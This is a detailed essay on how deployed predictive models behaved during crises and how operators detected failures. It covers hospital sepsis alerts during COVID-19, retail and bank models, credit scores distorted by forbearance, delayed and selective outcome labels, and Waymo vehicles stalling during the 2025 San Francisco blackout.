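Subasri and colleagues also used the alarm to trigger retraining, and report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a frozen model. Retraining may well have helped, but probably by much less. Even if the retrained model were perfect, a gain of 0.44 would mean the frozen model's AUROC was only 0.56, barely better than guessing, while the study's results for groups of diagnoses were mostly between 0.75 and 0.87.

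### Models that held up

Some models' performance changed little during the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested predictions of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, with more than 180,000 cases at each. AUROC did not change significantly from year to year for any of the six models. The paper reports no surge in alerts during the pandemic, whereas a hospital elsewhere switched off its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled. Several authors work for Dedalus, a hospital software vendor.

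The sepsis figures at one of the hospitals are less reassuring than the AUROC alone.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Alerts rose by 45% in three years while sepsis was no more common at the end than at the start. The rise began before the pandemic, and the paper links it to longer patient records. AUROC didn't reveal the increase because the ranking of patients stays the same if every risk score goes up together. Yearly figures could also hide a short surge in the spring of 2020.

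*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) followed a tool that predicts whether a blood culture will find bacteria. The tool ran unseen in the background at a hospital in Amsterdam from October 2021 to September 2022. Of 3,035 visits, 328 involved COVID-19, a disease absent from the tool's training data. The researchers plotted the tool's accuracy each month on a Shewhart control chart. No month fell outside the control limits, and the average AUROC of 0.78 matched earlier tests.

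This is evidence that a new disease does not necessarily damage every model, but the chart could have missed a moderate decline. With about 34 positive cultures a month, the monthly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05 from chance. With limits set at three standard errors, an AUROC of 0.65 would not trigger a signal, and one month's AUROC did fall to 0.68 without one. The study also began well after the first wave, by which time hospitals had adapted to COVID-19. The only chart that signaled a change tracked the share of patients admitted, which fell over the year while the tool's accuracy held steady.

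### Detectable, task-relevant and harmful shift

A monitor that raises an alarm while the model still works has detected a real change, but perhaps one that doesn't matter. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a shift. A shift is detectable if a statistical test can find it in the monitored numbers, task-relevant if it affects the information the model uses for its answers, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

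To separate the first property from the others, they used the last layer of two chest X-ray classifiers. That layer turns 1,024 features h into 18 outputs z:

z = Wh + b

A change δ in the features leaves every output unchanged if Wδ = 0. For example, if a model's only output is 2a − b, raising a by 1 and b by 2 changes both features but not the output. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind, and no output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. They then compared a monitor of the features with a monitor of five of the outputs, using an approximate form of MMD for both. The table also includes 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur, rotation and higher contrast, each tested on both classifiers.

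| Change | Feature monitor: alarms | Output monitor: alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Features changed, outputs the same | 100% | 0% |
| Images altered | 97% | 52% |

An operator with only the feature monitor would have received an alarm for each of the six harmless changes. The output monitor avoided those false alarms, but it can miss real failures. In the clinic example with the new virus, a concept shift made the forecasts badly wrong without changing the inputs or the outputs.

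The best signal also depended on the kind of harm. The shift in a model's average probability best predicted harm to the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the model's probabilities. Its predictions were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for a simple rule that expected the same harm from every change. The feature signals did no better than that rule. For losses in AUROC, however, the best feature signal had 57% of the simple rule's error, while the shift in average probability had 163%. Badea and colleagues compared the signals on AUROC only as a follow-up, so this evidence is weaker, but a hospital would still need to decide which kind of error it most wants to avoid before choosing a monitor.

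A change in a tool's outputs may also correctly reflect a change in the patients. *Tracking Results and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (tru-AI) in Radiology* (2020) found that a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain flagged a larger share of scans in April 2020 than in the preceding winter. The tool might have been making more mistakes, or people with minor head injuries might have stayed at home, leaving a higher proportion of serious cases. Someone would have to check the scans to find out which explanation was right.

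Badea and colleagues recommend using the monitors for different decisions. An alarm on features alone would lead staff to check scanner settings or where the images came from. Switching back to an older model would require evidence from the outputs or later outcomes, or a rule agreed in advance. Their tests used artificial changes and did not measure detection delay. Both original classifiers fell below the study's quality threshold, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, although two better ones gave the same result for changes that did not affect the outputs.

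### What a replay leaves out

Researchers who replay a crisis can choose the alarm settings after it has happened. Subasri and colleagues tried different p-value thresholds and sample sizes, and got the best results from retraining with a threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays. Their test period included the first wave, so the settings suited a crisis that had already happened. In 2019, a hospital would have had to choose them using data from ordinary times and guesses about the next shift. It would also have had to handle false alarms, since a daily test at 0.05 flags about 18 ordinary days a year for each model, and one at 0.01 flags about four.

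A replay doesn't test how a hospital would respond to an alarm. Kore and colleagues suggest that the hospital should measure the model's accuracy again, which requires new labels. If a radiologist needed two minutes per image, labelling 500 X-rays would have taken nearly 17 hours while COVID-19 patients were filling the wards. Kore and colleagues also note that institutions need guidance on what to do when a detector finds drift. Experience with live systems could help, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of shared monitoring between hospitals, found only a few recent reports on monitoring systems in operation.

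Records also omit some failures. Kore and colleagues excluded X-rays with incomplete reports or patient details, and kept only images from the ten most used machines. This is sensible for research, but staff are most likely to leave forms unfinished or bring an old portable scanner out of storage during a crisis. If doctors missed a diagnosis, the same mistake by the model may count as a correct answer. People who stayed at home are missing from the records.

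The models in these replays also had no influence on care, so their errors could not change which patients got a bed or what doctors recorded next. Every study here replays the same pandemic, which researchers chose because everyone already knew it had changed hospitals. They would probably never have replayed a shift that escaped notice at the time.

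## What alerted the operators of deployed models in 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported that there were too many. The model, which many US hospitals use, scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 100. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks before the pause.

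*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the complaints matched the number of alerts. The researchers used records from four health systems, including Michigan's, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the weeks by each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The table gives daily averages for all 24 hospitals together.

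| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before the first case | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| Day 0 (first case) | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| Day 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Day 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Day 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Day 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| Day 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Wong and colleagues compared the week that began 21 days before the first case with the week that began 21 days after it. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, but the number of alerts rose by 43%.

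### When a simple monitor could have raised an alarm

If the hospitals had kept a Shewhart chart with the eight earlier weeks as its baseline and limits three standard deviations from the average, the share of patients with an alert would have passed its limit of 10.3% in the week beginning on day 7. The number of alerts would have passed its limit of 1,047 only in the week beginning on day 21, after missing it by five the week before. Each week's figures are complete only at its end, so the two alarms would have come on about day 14 and day 28. The nurses' complaints led to the pause between day 21 and day 28. Monitoring the share could therefore have given a week or two of warning, while monitoring the number of alerts would have been no faster than the nurses.

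The number of patients with an alert rose later than the share with one because the total number of patients was falling. In the week beginning on day 7, there were 16% fewer patients than in the baseline, but the share with an alert was 17% higher, so the count hardly changed. A week later, patient numbers were 33% below baseline and the share was 68% above it, which put the count 13% above baseline. Patient numbers then stopped falling, and the count rose quickly.

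The earlier alarm would also have been harder to interpret. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, and the number of alerts had not risen by the week beginning on day 7. Staff who investigated might therefore have found only that more beds were empty, which they already knew. By day 21, the loss of healthier patients could not fully explain the higher share of patients with alerts. If alerts had continued at 921 a day and only patients without alerts had left, that share would have been 13.9% instead of 20.5%.

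No hospital could have used these pooled figures in March 2020. If patients trigger alerts independently, a hospital with one twenty-fourth of the patients would have had about a 40% chance of an alarm on the share of patients triggering alerts in the week beginning on day 7, and would almost certainly have had one the week after. Real hospitals varied more than this, particularly the smaller ones. Eight weeks is also a short baseline, and a chart with such tight limits might often raise an alarm during holidays or a bad flu season.

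Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the case is evidence that staff received more alerts than they could handle, but not necessarily that the model was failing. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, gives two possible reasons for the rise in alerts. More of the remaining patients may have needed an alert because they were sicker, or the change in patients may have made the model less accurate.

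If the first reason applied, the pause was more harmful because it silenced useful warnings. But even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, so they may not have suited COVID-19 patients. The study did not examine what happened to patients after the pause.

### Retail and banking

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, could check its model against results much more easily. The model predicts whether a shop has an item in stock, and the workers who collect orders mark whether they found each item. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that a measure of how many items these workers found fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, which alerted engineers that the model needed retraining. Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During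 a Pandemic* dates a fall of nearly 30% to the beginning of March. The accounts differ on the details, but both describe a measure of outcomes, and neither mentions a drift detector on the model's inputs.

Instacart noticed the problem but could not fix it quickly. It had been using 30 days of past orders to predict availability, so it cut this to a week or even three days and began running the model every hour. By June the measure had recovered only to about 85%. Using a shorter history lets the model adapt to new conditions faster, but it provides less data, and rare items may hardly appear in it.

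Instacart later explained that its models responded slowly to abrupt changes because they first needed many new observations. Its engineers therefore built thresholds they could adjust without retraining the models. For example, if an app listed only items with at least a 50% chance of being in stock, engineers could raise that threshold to 70% during a shortage. Customers would then order fewer out-of-stock items, but the app would also hide some items that were in stock.

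Queues outside shops and changes in opening hours also disrupted Instacart's models for forecasting demand, estimating how many orders the company could handle and assigning deliveries.

Evidence from banks is broader but less detailed. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% of banks in an August 2020 Bank of England survey said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) states that the survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, so 35% is about nine banks. Bholat and colleagues think the likely cause was the large changes in unemployment and mortgage payment relief, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

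The 35% groups banks together whether their monitors had raised an alarm, they had found the problem in a routine review, or they had only assumed it. Models at the other 65% may also have been harmed. Payment relief was still keeping many missed payments out of lenders' records, so some banks may not have had the outcome data they needed to check.

Bholat and colleagues add that a bank may find it harder to monitor a model bought from another company, because the detailed knowledge of how it works is outside the bank. Banks that buy the same model may also make the same mistakes at the same time. The sepsis alerts are a hospital example of a shared product whose behaviour changed in several organisations at about the same time.

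### How widely teams monitor models now

Monitoring is now common but not universal. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, and 77% said they monitored their systems in use. Of all respondents, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these. The sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited people through social media, direct messages and a paid survey site, and more than a third lived in Pakistan.

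*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) gives a lower figure. Practitioners reported that their teams monitored under 40% of the models in use. Both results can be true, because someone who monitors two models out of five would answer yes in the first survey and 40% in the second.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those that monitored had no continuous drift detection, which implies that under 30% of the whole sample had it. Such figures also depend on the definition of monitoring. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as monitoring only if it monitors most or all of its predictive AI, so a hospital that carefully monitored only its sepsis model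 might not count.

### What teams do with the alarms

Some popular detectors raise so many false alarms that staff have good reason to ignore them. The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts a measurement into bins. It then compares the share of recent data in each bin, a_i, with the baseline share, e_i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

A standard rule treats a value above 0.2 as drift. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested this rule on 30 daily batches drawn at random from one dataset, so there was no real drift.

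| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

Chance alone produces much of this. With ten equally common bins and n records, PSI averages roughly 9/n when nothing has changed. The average is 0.045 for 200 records but 0.18 for 50, so a monitor that checks a dozen measurements with 50 records each will almost always find one above 0.2. A crisis could cause false alarms by reducing the amount of data. If a lockdown cut a clinic's visits from 200 a day to 100, the rule could go from raising an occasional false alarm to raising one nearly every day, even if the remaining patients were just like the earlier ones.

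A detector that raises few false alarms can also miss real changes. In the same experiments, MMD, the method used in the Ontario and Toronto replays, raised very few false alarms but almost never detected changes of 5 to 20 years in people's ages. Those results used default settings, and better settings might have improved them. Singh also claims that a stricter threshold for repeated tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same number of false alarms with and without it, so that claim needs checking.

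*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running such systems, reports that repeated alerts with no clear action attached reduce trust and lead some teams to ignore or disable their monitors. In the 2025 survey, practitioners who described their difficulties also mentioned false alarms and alert fatigue. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but only about a third of participants answered the question about difficulties, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

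Even after a correct alarm, fixing the problem can take days. About 40% of the practitioners in that survey needed three days or more to find and fix a problem. At the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose by almost half from one week to the next, so a fix that took several days would have been designed for conditions that had already changed.

Some organisations may also lack a plan for responding to anomalies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Participants reported trouble detecting drift, setting baselines and obtaining reliable labels, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The report collects experts' views and does not estimate how many organisations have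 these problems. In healthcare, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that drift was a common complaint among interviewees.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, found that software largely automates observing a system and reporting problems, while people still do much of the investigation and response. Better software alone may therefore not be enough. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. An operator choosing a tool for a crisis would have little evidence of how it performs outside a test.

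### Failures that nobody noticed

Operators can describe only the failures that somebody noticed, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. The sepsis model produced more alerts, and nurses complained about the extra work. If the share of patients with an alert had instead fallen from 9% to 4%, nurses would have had less work. Doctors might have attributed the missed cases to the epidemic, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to suspect the model.

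This can badly distort the record. Suppose 100 models fail, 60 by producing too many alerts and 40 by producing too few. If operators notice 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will report 54 failures with too many alerts and four with too few. Anyone relying on their reports would conclude that 93% of failures produce too many alerts, and would not know about the other 42 failures.

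The 2025 survey provides weak evidence of such undercounting. About 75% of the practitioners who monitored their systems had encountered problems in use, compared with roughly half of those who did not. Monitoring may have revealed problems that other teams missed, but teams that have had trouble are also more likely to start monitoring, so the survey can't establish the cause.

Slow failures are especially easy to miss. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes models that researchers built to imitate commercial sepsis predictors and tested on a public set of hospital records. The AUROC of one, which used the same kinds of input as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade. A loss of about 0.02 a year is too gradual for a nurse to notice from one week to the next. Because the model was an imitation, the result does not prove that Epic's own model declined similarly.

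Researchers could estimate how many failures went unnoticed in 2020 by choosing deployed models at random, whether or not anyone had complained, and comparing the models' predictions with later outcomes.

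## When outcome data arrive late or not at all

Comparing a model's predictions with what later happened is the most direct way to detect concept shift, because a pure concept shift does not change the distribution of inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), an earlier review, notes that error-based methods measure a fall in performance directly but need ground truth. Waiting for ground truth does more harm in a crisis, because the model keeps making decisions in the meantime. The crisis can also lengthen the wait or prevent some outcomes from being recorded.

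### How long outcomes take

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives typical delays of several days for most card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical outcomes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that some fraud is discovered only through a later chargeback, when a bank reverses a disputed payment, and that a loan default may appear only months after the lending decision. Delays also vary within a field. A hospital can check a two-week mortality forecast after two weeks, but might need five years to check a forecast that cancer will return.

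*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of delayed labels on a simulated mental health classifier that received 300 cases a day. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. A precision monitor raised its alarm several steps late when labels were delayed by a week, and raised no alarm when they were delayed by a month. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so it gives little evidence of what would have happened later with the month's delay, but a month without warning could cover most of an epidemic's first wave.

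### A timeline for a lending model

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans on the 15th of each month and counts a loan as bad once a payment is 90 days late. Normally, 3% of its loans eventually go bad. At the start of March, conditions change so that 9% of new loans will go bad, although the applicants look the same as before.

| Date | Stage reached by the March loans | Loans made since the change | Extra bad loans among them |
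|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Lender pays out the money | 1,000 | 60 |
| 15 April | First payment due | 2,000 | 120 |
| 15 May | A missed first payment is 30 days late | 3,000 | 180 |
| 14 June | 60 days late | 3,000 | 180 |
| 14 July | 90 days late | 4,000 | 240 |

The change could appear in the 90-day arrears of new loans in July at the earliest. By then the lender has made 4,000 loans, of which 360 will go bad instead of 120. Older loans could show signs of the change slightly sooner, since a payment missed on 15 March is 90 days late on 13 June.

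Even in July there would be little evidence, because most borrowers who default make a few payments first. If one bad loan in ten fails at the first payment, the March loans would show about nine failures instead of the usual three. An alarm set three standard deviations above normal would go off only if there were at least nine failures, and the chance of that would be only slightly better than even.

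Payment relief would delay the evidence further. If the lender suspended payments from April to June, the first payment on the March loans would be due on 15 July and could not be 90 days late until 13 October. The lender would have made 7,000 loans by then.

### Missed payments in the US in 2020

The CARES Act, a US relief law passed in March 2020, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments (forbearance). It also paused payments on student loans held by the government. Many lenders offered similar relief on other loans. FinRegLab's *Disaster-Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) explains that an account with such relief had to keep its pre-pandemic status, as long as the borrower kept to the agreed terms. Someone who had been up to date could therefore pay nothing for months and still appear as "current". Another option under debate would have hidden even more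 by keeping all negative data out of credit reports for several months.

*Why is the Default Rate So Low?* (Dettling and Lambie-Hanson, 2021) compares recorded delinquency (late payment) with a measure that also counts borrowers in forbearance. The table uses the monthly figures the Federal Reserve published with that analysis.

| 2020 | February | April | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
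| Unemployment | 3.8% | 14.5% | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Mortgages: delinquent | 3.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Mortgages: delinquent or in forbearance | 5.7% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Car loans: delinquent | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Car loans: delinquent or in forbearance | 4.9% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 6.9% |

Recorded delinquency fell while unemployment rose sharply, but the broader measure roughly tracked unemployment. A lender that checked its model against the recorded figures would have concluded that the model was too pessimistic. Retraining the model on those figures might then have taught it that losing a job hardly affects repayment.

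The broader measure overstates the problem, since some people in forbearance kept paying. In *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) instead looked for loans whose balance had not fallen for three months. In September 2020, about 5.2% of households with one mortgage were not paying it but appeared current. The share for car loans was only 1.1%.

### Did credit scores hide a change in risk?

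There is strong evidence that credit scores hid the problem when households stopped paying. Kowalik and colleagues estimate that missing a first quarter of mortgage payments lowered a household's credit score by 11 to 14 points in 2019, but by only about one point under forbearance in 2020. Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that scores rose by an average of 14 points over a year for borrowers who had taken mortgage forbearance, compared with 7 for those who had not. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores 'May Lose Some Power' After Covid* (2021) reports that about 8% of borrowers entering forbearance were already behind on their payments, and that most of these borrowers then appeared as current.

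Researchers disagree about how much forbearance raised credit scores across the whole population. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, argue that it was the main cause of the rise. Kowalik and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to people using less of their credit card limits, and calculate that households with unpaid mortgages in forbearance made up less than 2% of the total. They estimate that without the protection forbearance gave, the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June 2020, rather than the actual 4.4.

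That calculation leaves out student loans. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, notes that paused student loans appeared as current and in repayment, which probably raised the scores of people who had been behind on them. Card use explained only 30% to 45% of the rise in scores, so card use and the student loan pause may both have been important. The pause affected scores for years. The average score from FICO, a credit scoring company, later fell to 714, which FICO attributes mainly to the return of student loan payments and reporting.

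A higher score could also indicate a different level of risk than before. In *The Role of Credit Scores*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) followed people whose scores had recently risen from below 600 to above it. These people had always had more credit card delinquency than average, but the gap became unusually wide for those whose scores rose during the pandemic. In a lending model, such a change in the risk associated with the same score would be concept shift, though Sánchez and Mori call the evidence only suggestive.

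*The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) found a related change among people whose scores stayed low. The share of borrowers with "subprime" scores, below 620, fell from about 23% to 18%, which left a riskier group behind. By late 2023, 15.2% of the money owed on subprime car loans was at least 30 days overdue, up from about 12% at the end of 2019. When the researchers grouped borrowers by their 2019 scores instead, the figure was 10.4%. A lender that assumed subprime borrowers were as risky as in 2019 would have been wrong, but the rise exaggerated the distress of borrowers as a whole.

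### The case that risk really fell

The reporting rules were only part of the reason delinquency was low in 2020. Between February and April, Americans' total income excluding government transfers fell by about 9%, but with transfers included it rose by about 10%. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson found that where income support was more generous by one standard deviation, the share of borrowers delinquent or in forbearance was about a quarter lower. They caution that this is a correlation, but the reporting rules cannot explain it because the share includes borrowers in forbearance.

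On this reading, the rise in many scores was justified, because people had paid down their debts and were less likely to default while the support lasted. A lender could not tell from payment records alone how much of that improvement would last after the support ended.

Later delinquency doesn't settle whether borrowers' scores were accurate in 2020. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that delinquency on credit cards and car loans began to rise in the third quarter of 2021 and reached or passed pre-pandemic levels by early 2023. But it also points to new borrowing, looser lending standards, and higher car prices and interest rates. Monthly payments on new car loans rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, which could have caused defaults among borrowers whose scores had been accurate in 2020.

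The claim that scores looked healthy while risk had changed is therefore well supported for borrowers who had stopped paying, but only partly right for the whole population, because government support both hid missed payments and temporarily lowered risk.

### When a decision prevents the outcome

Even prompt and accurate records leave out some outcomes. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also occurs in medical testing, child welfare and hiring, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). If a hospital tests only patients who look ill, it won't find out which of the untested patients were infected.

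A crisis can change which cases have outcomes to observe. Suppose a lender normally accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of them, or 5%, default. Ten of those defaults are among the safest 400. In a crisis everyone's risk doubles, but the lender accepts only the safest 400, and 20 default. The default rate is still 5%, so it would not reveal the increase in risk. The lender could detect the increase by comparing outcomes with predictions for the same kind of borrower, but it would still have no outcomes for the 600 applicants it rejected.

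US car lenders became more selective in 2020. *Delinquency Rates and the “Missing Originations” in the Auto Loan Market* (Bord and Nathe, 2022) found that new loans to people with low credit scores fell sharply, even though those people made more enquiries about credit. By June 2021 the delinquency rate on car loans was 1.92%. It would have been 2.20% if delinquency on new loans had followed the same trend as on older ones. Bord and Nathe conclude that the drop in new loans to risky borrowers explains up to 30% of the fall in delinquency since December 2019.

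Lenders sometimes guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, using an unusual set of loans that a lender had approved at random, and found that reject inference improved lending models only modestly. They also found that testing a model on accepted applicants alone made it look more accurate than it was. Their evaluation method reduces that error by using prior knowledge of how rejected applicants tend to behave, but a crisis could make that knowledge out of date.

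### Confidence-based estimates of accuracy

When outcomes are missing, an operator can try to estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. The simplest method, which *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (2022) calls average confidence, averages the probabilities the model gives to its predicted answers. For example, if a model gives 900 borrowers a 2% risk of default and 100 borrowers a 20% risk, and predicts that all of them will repay, its estimated accuracy is 96.2%.

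| Conditions | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 300 borrowers at 20% risk instead of 100 | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Same borrowers, but every risk triples | 96.2% | 88.6% |

The estimate correctly tracks a change in the mix of borrowers, but it misses a change in what each score means. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021) estimated accuracy on new data more successfully from the fall in average confidence between old and new data than from measures of how far the data had moved. But in the last row of the table, average confidence doesn't fall.

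Confidence-Based Performance Estimation (CBPE), a method from the monitoring company NannyML, uses calibrated probabilities in a similar way. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that CBPE usually overestimates performance when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which is when an operator most needs a reliable estimate. Even when the task stays the same, such estimates tend to be too high under natural shifts, as the calibration experiments would suggest. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes counting inputs too far from the training data as errors, but a borrower who has just lost a job would pass that check if their inputs still resembled the training data.

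Choosing the wrong assumption can be worse than making no estimate. Leest and colleagues used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one test they made customers less active, and in another they wiped the activity records of half of them, as a data fault might. One estimator assumed that the mix of customers had changed but customers with the same records were as likely to leave as before. The other assumed that the records had changed but the customers had not. The table shows the average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines the share of departures the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

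| What changed | Assume performance is unchanged | Assume a new mix of customers | Assume faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well only when its assumption was true. When both things changed, an operator would have done better to assume that performance had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues suggest tracking faults in the data pipeline separately. This helps show which assumption applies, but someone must have built the tracking beforehand.

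### Getting outcomes sooner

The lender in the timeline could watch for payments 30 days late instead of 90. The first possible sign would then come on 15 May, before it made the June loans, instead of on 14 July. This would also cause more false alarms, because many people who miss one payment catch up. An early measure also has to keep working when borrowers get payment relief. The status on a credit report did not do so in 2020, but a lender could still check whether money had arrived, much as Kowalik and colleagues checked whether balances had fallen.

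Another remedy is to label a small random sample quickly. A hospital could ask doctors to review 200 recent cases chosen at random, including cases the model considered safe. If the model was normally right 90% of the time, a fall to 80% would lower the expected number of correct answers from 180 to 160, a drop of almost five standard errors. At five minutes a case, the review would take about 17 hours of doctors' time.

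Checking a random sample takes much more work when the outcome is rare. If one card payment in 1,000 is normally fraudulent, a sample of 200 would probably contain no fraud even if the rate had tripled. A sample of 10,000 would then contain about 30 frauds instead of 10, but investigating them all at five minutes per payment would take more than 800 hours. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) mentions active evaluation, which selects the most informative cases to label. That can save work, but if the selection relies on the model's own scores, the operator should also label some randomly chosen cases in case those scores are wrong.

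For rejected applicants, the equivalent is to approve a few at random. Suppose the lender approves 200 applicants it would normally turn down, a quarter of them default, and each default costs $5,000. The lender loses $250,000 before counting interest earned, and 50 people have debts they can't repay. The loans also take months to produce outcomes, so the lender would have to approve some regularly in ordinary times to have any results early in a crisis.

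## When many systems ask for human help at once

Deferring a decision, labelling a sample and investigating an alarm all take staff time, and employers normally plan for requests that arrive roughly independently. A crisis can trigger requests from hundreds of systems within the same hour, all for the same reason. In the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, for example, Waymo's driverless taxis stood at dead traffic lights while waiting for remote staff to reply.

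### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area for some time between noon and 11 PM. Waymo designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. However, a vehicle sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

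The timeline combines Waymo's filing with the city's, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo's vehicles begin to detect dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
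| About 3:00 PM | Waymo starts to recall some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers start to call its hotline for first responders |
| About 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:28 PM | City staff call the hotline about a disabled Waymo vehicle that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a vehicle that is blocking a fire unit; ten minutes later, one of them is still on hold |
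| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 PM | Reports to the city about driverless vehicles reach their peak |

The vehicles detected the unusual conditions well. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo noticed no particular trouble in the first few hours. Requesting confirmation was also reasonable for any one vehicle. But so many requests arrived at once that the human agents fell behind, and some vehicles stopped at junctions until they got a reply. Waymo logged 1,593 events that met the regulator's definition of a stop of two minutes or more in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help.

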